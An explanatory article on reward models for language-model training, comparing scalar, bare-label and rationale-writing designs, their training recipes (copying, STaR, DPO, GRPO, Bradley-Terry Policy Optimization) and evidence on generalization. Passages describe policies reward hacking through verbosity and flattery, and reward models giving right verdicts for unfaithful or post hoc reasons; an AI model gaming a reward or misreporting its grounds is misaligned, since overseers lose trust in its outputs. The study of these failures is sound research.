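# Do reward models that explain their verdicts generalize preferences differently from those that do not?

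## What does it mean for a reward model to explain its verdict?

A reward model predicts which of several responses to a prompt people would prefer. Companies that build AI assistants use reward models to train language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The most common reward models output only a number. Others write out reasons before giving a verdict, and it is an open question whether this changes how well the learned preferences carry over to situations the training data did not cover.

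Reward models exist because much of what people want from an assistant is hard to specify. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is kind, for example, but most people, shown two such letters, can say which they would rather receive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such preferences to train language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model (the "policy") against the reward model's scores. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, as Lambert stresses, so it matters a good deal how it scores responses unlike those in its training data.

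### From comparisons to scores

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), built at the chip company Nvidia, is one example of such data. Annotators read a conversation and two candidate responses from different models. They chose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejected both responses, and justified the choice in one or two sentences. Three to five people judged each sample independently. The published set contains 40,476 samples, and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions contributed. The team kept the three annotations that agreed best on each sample, discarded samples where those three still differed widely, and averaged the three grades for each remaining sample.

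That filtering hides the fact that people's preferences differ. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices learns what labelers tend to prefer as a group, and because they disagree, it cannot match every individual choice.

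The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score *r*, and that the gap between two scores sets the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 that people prefer A. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability because the formula uses only the gap, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself.

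During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotators chose. In the illustration, the penalty is 0.37 if they chose A and 1.17 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty. The calculation doesn't use the annotators' written justifications or any other information about why they chose a response.

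### Three designs on one prompt

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) contains an example simple enough to illustrate all the designs. The prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is a full sentence that names sharks, whales and dolphins.

A scalar reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. It reads the prompt with each response separately and returns, say, 1.2 for response A and 0.4 for response B. These numbers don't show whether the count of animals, the brevity, or something else made the difference.

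The bare-label design keeps the language model's ordinary output layer. The model reads an instruction, the prompt and both responses together, and outputs a single token, "A" or "B". The probability it gives to "A" serves as the preference probability. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with two labels this probability again depends on a difference, here between the raw scores of the two tokens. It also shows that the training penalty, with a common adjustment called label smoothing, is the Bradley-Terry penalty plus one extra term. The model now sees both responses at once, but a reader learns no more than before about the grounds of its verdict.

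In the remaining design, the model writes a rationale and then the label. The model that Mahan and colleagues trained this way first wrote that response A lacks depth, then that the user had asked for two species and B names three, and it chose A. The same underlying language model, prompted to judge but not trained for it, also wrote a rationale. It went through helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, in the order a standard judging prompt (reprinted by Lambert) lists them, repeatedly credited B with more detail, and chose B. So a written rationale doesn't guarantee a sensible verdict, though in this case it does suggest where the judgment went wrong.

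The vocabulary is a trap here. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the field into discriminative models, which have the linear layer, and generative ones, which output either written critiques or token probabilities. On that division a bare-label model is "generative" even though it explains nothing. The line that matters for explanation runs elsewhere:

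| Design | Output for the ocean prompt | Written reasons? | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | One number per response | No | Direct-score reward model |
| Bare label | "A" or "B" | No | Direct-score and generative |
| Rationale, then label | A paragraph, then "A" or "B" | Yes | Reasoning reward model, also generative |

"LLM judge" is a looser term for any large language model (LLM) used to evaluate responses, whether or not it was trained to do so.

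### Votes, single scores and pairs

Language models pick each token partly at random, so a reasoning reward model can produce different rationales and verdicts when run repeatedly on the same pair of responses. This variation provides a measure of confidence, which the design otherwise lacks. For example, if a model writes 32 rationales on the ocean prompt and 24 of them end in "A", we can use this share, 24/32 or 0.75, as the probability that A is better. Mahan and colleagues take majority votes over 32 samples and show how to convert a preference probability *p* into a Bradley-Terry score gap, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is about 1.1 when *p* is 0.75.

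Counting votes gives only a coarse estimate of the probability, since with 32 votes it moves in steps of about three percentage points. A unanimous vote also implies an infinite gap between the two responses' scores, which no training procedure can use directly. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) keeps the information lost in counting votes by averaging the probability the model assigns to its final token after each of 32 rationales. Both methods need much more computation than a scalar model, which reads each response once, because the reasoning model has to write 32 rationales.

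Their verifier also differs from the ocean example because it judges one solution at a time, which is called *pointwise* judging. It is given a math problem and a proposed solution, and asked whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability that it answers with the token "Yes". They train one version that answers immediately and another that first checks the solution step by step. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each before a 20% discount for buying both, and the solution applies the discount to a single 10 dollars. The written check calculates that the bundle should cost 16 dollars, not 8, and ends with "No".

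*Pairwise* judging compares two responses directly. It suits questions with no correct answer, but it is awkward to use for training a policy, which requires a score for each response. The simplest remedy is to compare every response with a fixed reference. Wang and colleagues, in the GRAM paper, do this twice, with the new response first in one comparison and second in the other, because models of this kind tend to be biased toward one position. If the new response wins with probability 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second (illustrative figures), its score is the average, 0.7. Comparing all responses with one another is more thorough, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 120 for 16 responses.

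Scalar models learn from pairs but judge pointwise, so their rankings are always consistent. A pairwise judge, by contrast, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Reasons before the verdict and reasons after it

A language model computes each token from the tokens before it, so a rationale can affect the verdict only if the model writes the rationale first. The rationale then becomes part of the input from which the model computes the verdict, and different reasons can lead to a different verdict.

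In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT explain its ratings either before or after giving them. On most of the qualities they tested, ratings given before the explanation still tracked human ratings better than ratings from a score-only prompt. The explanation came too late to cause this, but the request for it preceded the rating, and Chiang and Lee suggest that the request biases the model toward ratings that are easier to justify. A comparison between a model that explains and one that does not can therefore confuse the effect of the reasons with the effect of asking for them.

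Writing the reasons before the verdict makes it possible for them to influence it, but doesn't show that they did. The model's internal state may already lean heavily toward one response before it writes the first word of the rationale, in which case the text is a post hoc rationalization (a plausible justification for a verdict settled on other grounds). Some training data consists of such rationalizations. In one of the methods that Mahan and colleagues test, they give a model the correct verdict, have it write reasons that lead up to it, and use the resulting text, with the reasons first, as training data.

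### What has to change before generalization is in question

A reward model generalizes when its verdicts still match the intended preferences even though something has changed since training. Three things can change, and handling one of them well is weak evidence that the model will handle the others.

A reward model can be tested on new prompts. In the GRAM paper, Wang and colleagues train on a large preference collection, then test on 1,000 held-out samples from that collection and 3,000 samples from a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The held-out samples are in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the training data, while the benchmark is out-of-distribution. These labels are relative only to the preference data, and the underlying language model may already have been trained on text similar to the benchmark.

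The prompts can also be familiar while the responses are misleading. Lambert lists habits that models pick up from preference data, including long-windedness, heavy formatting and flattery of the user. A person can exploit such a habit by writing a response with wrong content in an attractive form. A policy can also learn to produce such responses during training without anyone intending it. When its score rises but its responses get no better by the intended standard, researchers call this reward hacking. Training a policy against a reward model tests the reward model more harshly than a fixed test set does, because a weakness that appears in one response out of a thousand barely lowers average accuracy, but optimization can make that kind of response typical.

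Finally, the values themselves can change, so that the same two responses to the same prompt call for a different verdict. For potentially harmful requests, the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The developers also hired separate labelers, who had produced none of the training data, to see whether the results held for other people's preferences. Mahan and colleagues expect, but do not test, an advantage for reasoning reward models when values conflict, because such models can represent the reasons behind each view and a single Bradley-Terry score cannot.

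### Three things a good rationale might be

A "good" rationale can be one that convinces readers, one that matches the reasons people gave, or one that reports what determined the verdict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They argue that human judges can assess only plausibility, because anyone who could see directly whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation.

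They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help but would learn nothing from the highlights about how it reached its answers.

A plausible explanation can also differ from a human's reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model picks the same answer as the human critic, explaining that both are factually correct but this one is better structured. That explanation sounds plausible, but the critic preferred the answer because the other one contains historical errors.

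Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure this sort of agreement. They break the human justification into separate points, have the model list its own reasons, and use another language model to match the lists one to one, so that a single vague complaint cannot match several human points. They call the share of human points recovered the *rationale consistency*. In one example, which concerns advertisements for a game called Tips with a limit of 100 characters, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the response that the human experts chose. The experts gave four reasons, and o3 recovers three of them, including the missing product name and the broken limit, scoring 75%. The smaller o3-mini lists as its reasons the emojis, the clear labels and a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters, and scores 0%.

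Wang and colleagues, who devised the measure, describe right verdicts for wrong reasons as "deceptive alignment". That seems too strong for the o3-mini case. If the emojis and the heading really did tip the verdict, the list that scored 0% was a faithful account of bad reasons. And o3 could have listed genuine flaws after something else had settled its verdict. Overlap with human reasons cannot show whether a rationale is faithful, because it compares the rationale with what people wrote, not with what happened inside the model.

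Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires an intervention. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one method: erase the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the decision changes. For o3-mini, that would mean deleting the emojis and the heading and asking again. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will pass every such test, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs.

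## How do reward models learn to write reasons?

Preference data contain at most a sentence or two of justification, while a reasoning reward model may write several hundred words before its verdict. Developers have to get this longer reasoning from another model or from the reward model's own attempts, and this choice affects what the reward model learns.

### Copying a stronger model

The most direct method is to have a stronger language model write rationales and train the reward model to reproduce them. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, August 2024) used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, as the teacher. The teacher picked the better response in each pair and wrote step-by-step feedback on both. Smaller Llama 3 models then learned to write similar feedback through supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of the example text more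 probable given the tokens before it.

In Critique-out-Loud, the model writes its critique as text, then a small added layer takes the prompt, response and critique and outputs a number, as in a scalar reward model. Before training that layer, the team replaced the teacher's critiques with the model's own, since those are what the layer receives in use. When the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 responses, skipping this replacement lowered the win rate of the chosen responses by 3.31 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.56 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

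Copying trains the student model to match the teacher's text. If a rationale has 300 tokens and the verdict has one, 300 of the 301 terms in the training loss concern the wording of the rationale. Training therefore penalizes the student for sound reasons that the teacher didn't give and rewards it for repeating the teacher's mistakes. The student may also pick up some of the teacher's knowledge and taste, which makes it harder to attribute any later improvement to reasoning itself.

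Copying a teacher's rationales doesn't ensure that they agree with the preference labels. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write rationales for slightly under 9,000 preference pairs, and about a quarter were wrong, mostly on the harder chat prompts. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sampled several rationales per pair from a reasoning model and kept the longest one with the right verdict, because longer rationales tend to contain more self-checking. They also contain more redundancy, which the student copied and the team then tried to reduce with further training.

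### Learning from its own attempts

The Self-Taught Reasoner method (STaR) trains a model on its own rationales, without a teacher model. In the version that Mahan and colleagues adapted to reward modeling, the model writes a rationale and a verdict for each pair of responses. The developers keep the output if the verdict matches the label and discard it otherwise. They fine-tune the model on the outputs they kept, then repeat the process with the fine-tuned model.

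The filter checks only the verdict, which is a weak check for preferences because a guess between two responses is right half the time. Suppose a model judges 50 of 100 pairs for sound reasons and always gets them right, but writes irrelevant reasons for the other 50 and guesses. About 75 rationales will pass the filter, and a third of those will be irrelevant. Fine-tuning then treats all 75 as equally good examples.

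STaR also learns nothing from the rationales it discards. To use them, Mahan and colleagues pair a rationale that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict on the same two responses. They then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. The penalty for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(z_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(z_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_l)}\right)$$

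Here *z_w* is the text with the right verdict and *z_l* the text with the wrong one, each including its rationale. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. The constant β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is the same S-shaped function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. The formula is the Bradley-Terry penalty applied to two judgments instead of two responses.

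The two texts push the model in opposite directions, so the effects of what they share roughly cancel and training concentrates on their differences. The difference may be a real insight or little more than the verdict. Either way, training favors one text based on the label, and nobody checks the reasons. The next section discusses the quite different test results of STaR with and without DPO.

### Writing backward from the answer

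The model gets some pairs wrong on every attempt, which leaves STaR with no rationale to keep for them. STaR then gives the model the right answer as a hint, and the model writes the kind of post hoc rationalization mentioned earlier. A stronger model can also write these rationalizations. For example, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each of Claude's wrong rationales together with the right answer, and o3 wrote a corrected version.

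The training example leaves out the hint, so the student sees a rationale that appears to lead to the verdict. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their model's critiques sometimes took shortcuts when it had the hint, especially on reasoning tasks. A writer who already knows that solution B is correct has little need to check the algebra. The team concluded that the model also needed reinforcement learning, in which it has to reach verdicts without a hint.

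### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Here the model writes new rationales at each stage of training, and a simple rule compares each verdict with the label. Training then makes the rationales whose verdicts match more likely and the others less likely. Most recent systems do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics.

Reinforcement learning needs an estimate of how well the model should do on a prompt, so that each result can be judged against it. The older approach trains a second model, called a critic, to make this estimate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the critic is typically as large as the model being trained, and that GRPO avoids the need for one by comparing several attempts at the same prompt.

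RM-R1, for example, writes seven judgments of the same pair. Each earns a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each judgment's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{\text{reward}_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If five of the seven judgments are right, each right one has an advantage of about 0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.45, so training reinforces a rare success strongly. If all seven are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns essentially nothing from the pair, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes of GRPO in general. Training raises the probability of the tokens in judgments with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in those with a negative advantage. A limit on the size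 of each update and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep the changes gradual.

Every token in a judgment shares the same advantage, so when the verdict is right, a false sentence is reinforced as much as a decisive one. In an example that Chen and colleagues present as a success, the prompt asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gives accuracy the highest weight and correctly prefers response B. One reason in its rationale is that response A lists "vision loss", supposedly an untypical symptom. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and vision problems are among its recognized complications. Outcome-only training, which rewards a correct verdict regardless of the quality of the rationale, would still give this doubtful objection full credit.

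Rewarding only verdicts can still change the reasons a model writes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, first taught a model to write two kinds of rationale. One covers many criteria and suits matters of taste, while the other solves the problem before judging and suits questions with a correct answer. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only agreement with the label, and it matched the kind of rationale to the task more closely. Such training tends to reinforce reasoning habits that improve verdicts, but it can leave in place habits that don't affect them.

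### Where the best-known systems fit

Most systems combine several training methods. DeepSeek-GRM (Liu et al.) writes its own evaluation principles, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. The team first filters the training data as STaR does, giving the model hints on difficult pairs, and also drops pairs that the model always gets right. They then train it with GRPO, using a reward of +1 if the model scores the best response above all others and −1 otherwise.

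In *J1*, a paper from Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) train ordinary Llama models with GRPO, without any example rationales. They reward correct verdicts and add a further reward only if the model reaches the right verdict with the responses in both orders, which discourages it from favoring a position. A pointwise version earns its reward if it scores the better response higher. They compare J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same 22,000 pairs through two rounds of DPO. On the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, the large J1 model scored 69.6% to EvalPlanner's 67.9%, and the small one scored 59.8% to EvalPlanner's 54.1%. This suggests that learning from fresh attempts has some advantage over learning from a fixed collection of them.

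*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also rewards only the verdict and uses no example rationales for judging. However, its starting models had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

| System | Date | Source of the first rationales | What later training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-out-Loud | August 2024 | Llama-3.1-405B | A higher score for the preferred response, plus fluent critiques |
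| STaR with DPO | October 2024 | Its own attempts | Right-verdict rationales over wrong-verdict ones |
| DeepSeek-GRM | April 2025 | Its own attempts, some with hints | The top score for the best response |
| RM-R1 | May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with repairs by o3 | The right verdict |
| Think-RM | May 2025 | A reasoning model's longest correct attempts | The right verdict |
| J1 | May 2025 | None | The right verdict, also with the order reversed |
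| Reward Reasoning Model | May 2025 | None for judging | The right verdict |

The prompt shapes the rationales too. RM-R1 is prompted to classify the task first, then to write weighted criteria for a chat task or solve the problem for a reasoning task. The Reward Reasoning Model's prompt includes criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, and an instruction not to favor a response for its position or length. When a model with this prompt writes that it is disregarding length, it may just be following the instruction.

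The verdict treated as correct does not always come from a person. Llama-3.1-405B chose all the preferred responses for Critique-out-Loud, and GPT-4o labeled some of the pairs for the Reward Reasoning Model. In most of J1's pairs, the worse response is a reply to a deliberately altered version of the user's instruction. A model can learn to spot such replies without learning much about what people prefer.

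### The rationale as a hidden step

A little probability theory shows what these recipes have in common. Let *x* stand for the prompt with its two responses, *y* for the preference and *z* for the rationale. The data contain *x* and *y*, but *z* is hidden. The model writes a rationale with probability *p(z|x)* and then reaches the labeled preference with probability *p(y|x,z)*. Since it might have written many different rationales, its overall probability of reaching that preference is an average over all of them:

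$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(y\mid x,z_i)$$

Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so one samples *n* rationales and averages over them. The majority vote over 32 rationales described earlier is a rough version of the same calculation.

Bradley-Terry training raises the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeled preference. With a hidden rationale, the result depends on whether one averages over rationales before or after taking the logarithm. Suppose the model writes two rationales, and the labeled preference has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The separate logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30, and their average is −1.20. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average unless the labeled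 preference has the same probability after every rationale.

Fine-tuning the verdict separately after each sampled rationale maximizes the mean of the logs, which heavily penalizes a single misleading rationale. If training raises the probability of the labeled verdict after the weaker of two rationales from 0.1 to 0.2, the mean of the logs rises by 0.35 but the log of the mean by only 0.10. The data bear on the log of the mean, because the label specifies the verdict but not the reasoning that should lead to it.

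Reinforcement learning on verdict correctness takes no logarithm at all. It raises the plain average, 0.5 in the example, so that moving one pair from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as moving another from 0.8 to 0.9. On the logarithmic scale the first improvement is worth 0.69 and the second only 0.12. Likelihood training therefore works hardest on the pairs that the model gets badly wrong. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the weights but doesn't reproduce this pattern.)

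### Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, built a training method on this view. Their model judges pointwise. Like the math verifier described earlier, it writes a rationale and then scores the response by the probability of "Yes", here in answer to a question such as "Is this response good?" Averaging over four rationales gives a value *q* for each response, and the preference probability is

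$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{q_A}{q_A+q_B}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log *q* as the score. Since each *q* is an average over hidden rationales, the probability is a ratio of averages, and standard reinforcement learning doesn't optimize its logarithm. Feng and colleagues estimate the direction of improvement directly from the samples. If people chose A, it is

$$\frac{q_B}{q_A+q_B}\left(\nabla\log q_A-\nabla\log q_B\right)$$

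where ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that would raise the quantity after it fastest. The fraction in front, which they call the misalignment weight, is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong preference. For a pair with *q* values of 0.5 and 0.4, it is 0.44. For a pair that the model already handles well, say 0.9 and 0.1, it is only 0.10.

Inside the brackets, each rationale counts in proportion to the "Yes" probability that followed it. If the four rationales for A lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, their shares are 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%, and training favors the first most strongly. The sign is reversed for the rejected response, so training makes the rationales that led to the highest "Yes" probabilities less likely. The team still updates the rationales with GRPO's formula, but uses these shares instead of a simple reward for being right.

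Their case against standard reinforcement learning is that it treats a human comparison as if it were the answer to a math problem. It gives every pair the same weight, so the model overfits the pairs it has already learned and neglects the rest, which in their view can harm generalization. These are their accuracy figures (in percent) for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Training | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Math |
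|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no rationale | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| GRPO, pairwise | 63.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| GRPO, pointwise | 55.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| The same without the misalignment weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

The last row is the best evidence for their explanation, since removing only the weight lowers accuracy by 11 points on helpfulness and harmlessness and by almost 20 on math. The GRPO rows are harder to interpret. The team records any accuracy below 50% as 50% and says such low scores usually come from formatting errors. Those models may have failed to produce a readable verdict rather than learned preferences that don't generalize. They also lacked the warm-up on example rationales that teaches RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM the format.

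Feng and colleagues anticipate this objection and test the published 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which did have a warm-up. It scored 62.7%, 52.2% and 55.0% on the three tasks, well below a Bradley-Terry model built on the same base, and further fine-tuning on their data barely helped. But Chen and colleagues found that GRPO without any warm-up raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 85.8% to 89.5% on RewardBench, though they compared it with the untrained model, not a Bradley-Terry one. Standard reinforcement learning can evidently go wrong on small models, but it doesn't always do so. The test pairs in the three tasks also resembled the training pairs, so the results show how well the models generalize to new examples of a familiar kind, not how they perform out of distribution.

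### What the label leaves open

Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization uses the label better, but the label still contains no information about reasons. In one sample rationale from Feng and colleagues, the model evaluates directions for making a cappuccino and lists the missing ratio of coffee to milk as a flaw under "Harmlessness". The ratio has nothing to do with harm, but nothing in the training would correct this mistake as long as the preferred response was still rated higher.

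Copying does constrain the model's reasons, but only to resemble the teacher's. A few newer methods, such as *EnGRICH* (2026), tie the model's reasons to human ones by training with critiques that people wrote. With STaR, DPO on rationales, backward writing and GRPO, the label affects the reasons only through the verdict. Two models can therefore agree on nearly every training pair even if one checks facts and the other rewards confident prose. The difference will show only on prompts where the more confident response is wrong.

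## Do reasoning reward models judge unfamiliar prompts better?

In October 2024, Mahan and colleagues trained reasoning and non-reasoning reward models on the same preference pairs, then tested them on other data. Their results set the expectation that reasoning reward models generalize better. They started every model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the training collection and on RewardBench, whose four categories are Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

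The abstract reports an out-of-distribution advantage of 10 to 45% over Bradley-Terry models, but the size of the advantage depends on the training data and on the direct-score model used for comparison.

### The 2024 result

One of their training collections, UltraFeedback, has 61,000 pairs and centers on following general instructions. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench |
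|---|---|---|
| Untrained, label only | 52.3 | 60.6 |
| Untrained, reasons first | 67.8 | 75.2 |
| Trained, label only | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| Trained with STaR, reasons first | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| Trained with STaR and DPO, reasons first | 73.9 | 81.9 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8% for the untrained model on RewardBench.)

On familiar data, the scalar model, the bare-label model and the reasoning model trained with DPO all scored between 73 and 74%. But on RewardBench, the reasoning model beat the bare-label model by three points, and the bare-label model beat the scalar model.

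Training with STaR alone left the model's scores about the same. Adding DPO, which also trains on the failed rationales, raised scores by more than six points on UltraFeedback and almost five on RewardBench. So a reward model can write reasons before every verdict and still do worse than one that writes none, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

Most of the three-point lead came from Safety, where the reasoning model scored 91.0% and PairRM, the best direct-score model in that category, scored 81.8%. The bare-label model did about as well as the reasoning model on Chat, Chat-Hard and Reasoning.

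The lead also depended on repeated sampling. Majority voting over 32 rationales added 3.8 points on RewardBench, more than the whole lead. With one rationale per pair, the model would have scored about 78.1%, slightly below the bare-label model.

The contrast was much sharper on the other collection, UltraInteract, which consists of math, coding and logic problems. On familiar data, the direct-score models scored about 94% and the reasoning model 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning prompts, the scalar model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, the bare-label model scored 70.8%, and the reasoning model scored 87.2%. Voting added only 4.9 points on RewardBench in this experiment, so it can't explain the 16-point gap between the reasoning and bare-label models. Even the untrained model scored 76.6% when it reasoned first, higher than both direct-score models.

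A model that scores below chance must be relying on some cue that goes with good solutions in one collection and bad solutions in the other. Mahan and colleagues don't identify the cue.

Training on UltraInteract didn't improve any of the models outside the dataset's own subject. On the rest of RewardBench, the model without this training scored highest, at 78.0%. The reasoning model scored 75.0%, and the direct-score models scored lower still.

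### Rationales that only work at home

Mahan and colleagues also trained a model on rationales written to justify the known answer. It matched the DPO-trained model on held-out pairs from both collections, but on RewardBench it scored below both that model and the untrained one.

The backward rationales may be unlike anything the model would write by itself. The model learns to produce such text on prompts like those in training, but on a new kind of prompt it writes something different, which the training never shaped.

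A further experiment only partly supports the idea that a model's own rationales generalize better. The first round of rationales came from a stronger model, and later rounds came from the reward model itself. When the first round came from GPT-4, RewardBench accuracy rose from 69.6% after one round to 78.3% after three. When it came from the larger Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 63.4%. Accuracy on the familiar UltraFeedback data fell only from 70.5% to 69.6%, so testing on that data alone would not have revealed the large drop on RewardBench.

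### Does the advantage grow with unfamiliarity?

A reasoning reward model might judge unfamiliar prompts better because it is more accurate everywhere, or because it loses less accuracy than a direct-score model when the data change. The UltraInteract result is an example of the second, since the reasoning model was less accurate than the direct-score model before the data changed but more accurate afterward.

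Other comparisons look more like a general advantage for reasoning models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), collects results from two teams that built both kinds of verifier on the same base model and used them to find correct solutions to reasoning problems. On the five tests that resembled the training data, the reasoning verifier led by 2 to 8 points, or 4.7 on average. On the four that didn't, it led by 3 to 9 points, or 5.4 on average. Liu, Xu and colleagues read many of these values off published charts, so the two averages are effectively equal. The reasoning verifiers' advantage was about the same on familiar and unfamiliar problems.

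*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that reasoning reduces error by a larger proportion as problems move away from the training data, though it studies value models (the critics used in reinforcement learning), not preference models. It compares a model that reasons with one that outputs only a number, first on problems from the training collection, then on easier and harder math, and finally on general science. Reasoning lowered the squared error modestly on familiar problems and by more than half on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) similarly reports that a scalar reward model overfits its training data and generalizes poorly beyond that data. These results leave open how much of the advantage is due to the reasoning itself.

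### Fourteen subjects instead of one

Most of this evidence comes from math and related fields. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of subjects in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, using multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, psychology and history. They compared four reward models built on the same base model, two that scored solutions directly and two that wrote reasons. Within each pair, one model judged the solution as a whole and the other judged it step by step.

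The reasoning model that judged whole solutions performed best, with no notable weakness in any field. The one that checked step by step was not competitive, although it had done well in math. Lee and colleagues trained all four reward models on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, and the outcome was the same when they tested them on solutions by four other language models. The questions still came from the fields used in training, so the experiment is a better test of unfamiliar responses than of unfamiliar prompts.

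The failure of the step-by-step model shows that the form of the reasoning matters too. This model rejects a solution at the first step it judges wrong. If it judges each sound step correctly 98% of the time, it accepts a flawless 10-step solution with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, but a flawless 30-step solution only about 55% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove a more general result. Under their assumptions, the squared error of a step-by-step model (on a logarithmic scale) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of a model that judges the whole solution has an upper bound that doesn't depend on length.

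In one math benchmark, the step-by-step models did particularly badly on solutions that go wrong and then recover, which made up 15% of the cases.

The training data made the step-by-step model's problems worse. As in most of the recipes described above, Lee and colleagues kept only rationales whose verdicts matched the labels. A step-by-step rationale has to match at every step up to the first error, which is hard for long solutions, so the filter removed many of the rationales for those solutions. About 172,000 rationales remained for the whole-solution model and 94,000 for the step-by-step model, which was therefore trained on too few long solutions before being tested on them.

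In another experiment, they trained and tested each model within a single field. The direct-score models lost a lot of accuracy compared with training on all 14 fields, while the reasoning models lost little or even gained. This suggests that reasoning models need less data. It doesn't show that they transfer better between fields, because every model had trained on the fields it was tested on. All the questions had a correct answer, so the study provides little evidence about preferences in the ordinary sense.

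### What the standard benchmarks test

For preferences, researchers mostly rely on four public benchmarks, which measure rather different things.

| Benchmark | Typical task | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the preferred response in chat, safety, math or code | By now, little except Chat-Hard |
| RM-Bench | Tell a correct response from a subtly wrong one | Small errors, sometimes in the more attractive response |
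| RMB | Pick the best response across many everyday uses | Variety, and several rivals at once |
| JudgeBench | Tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one | One has to know or work out the answer |

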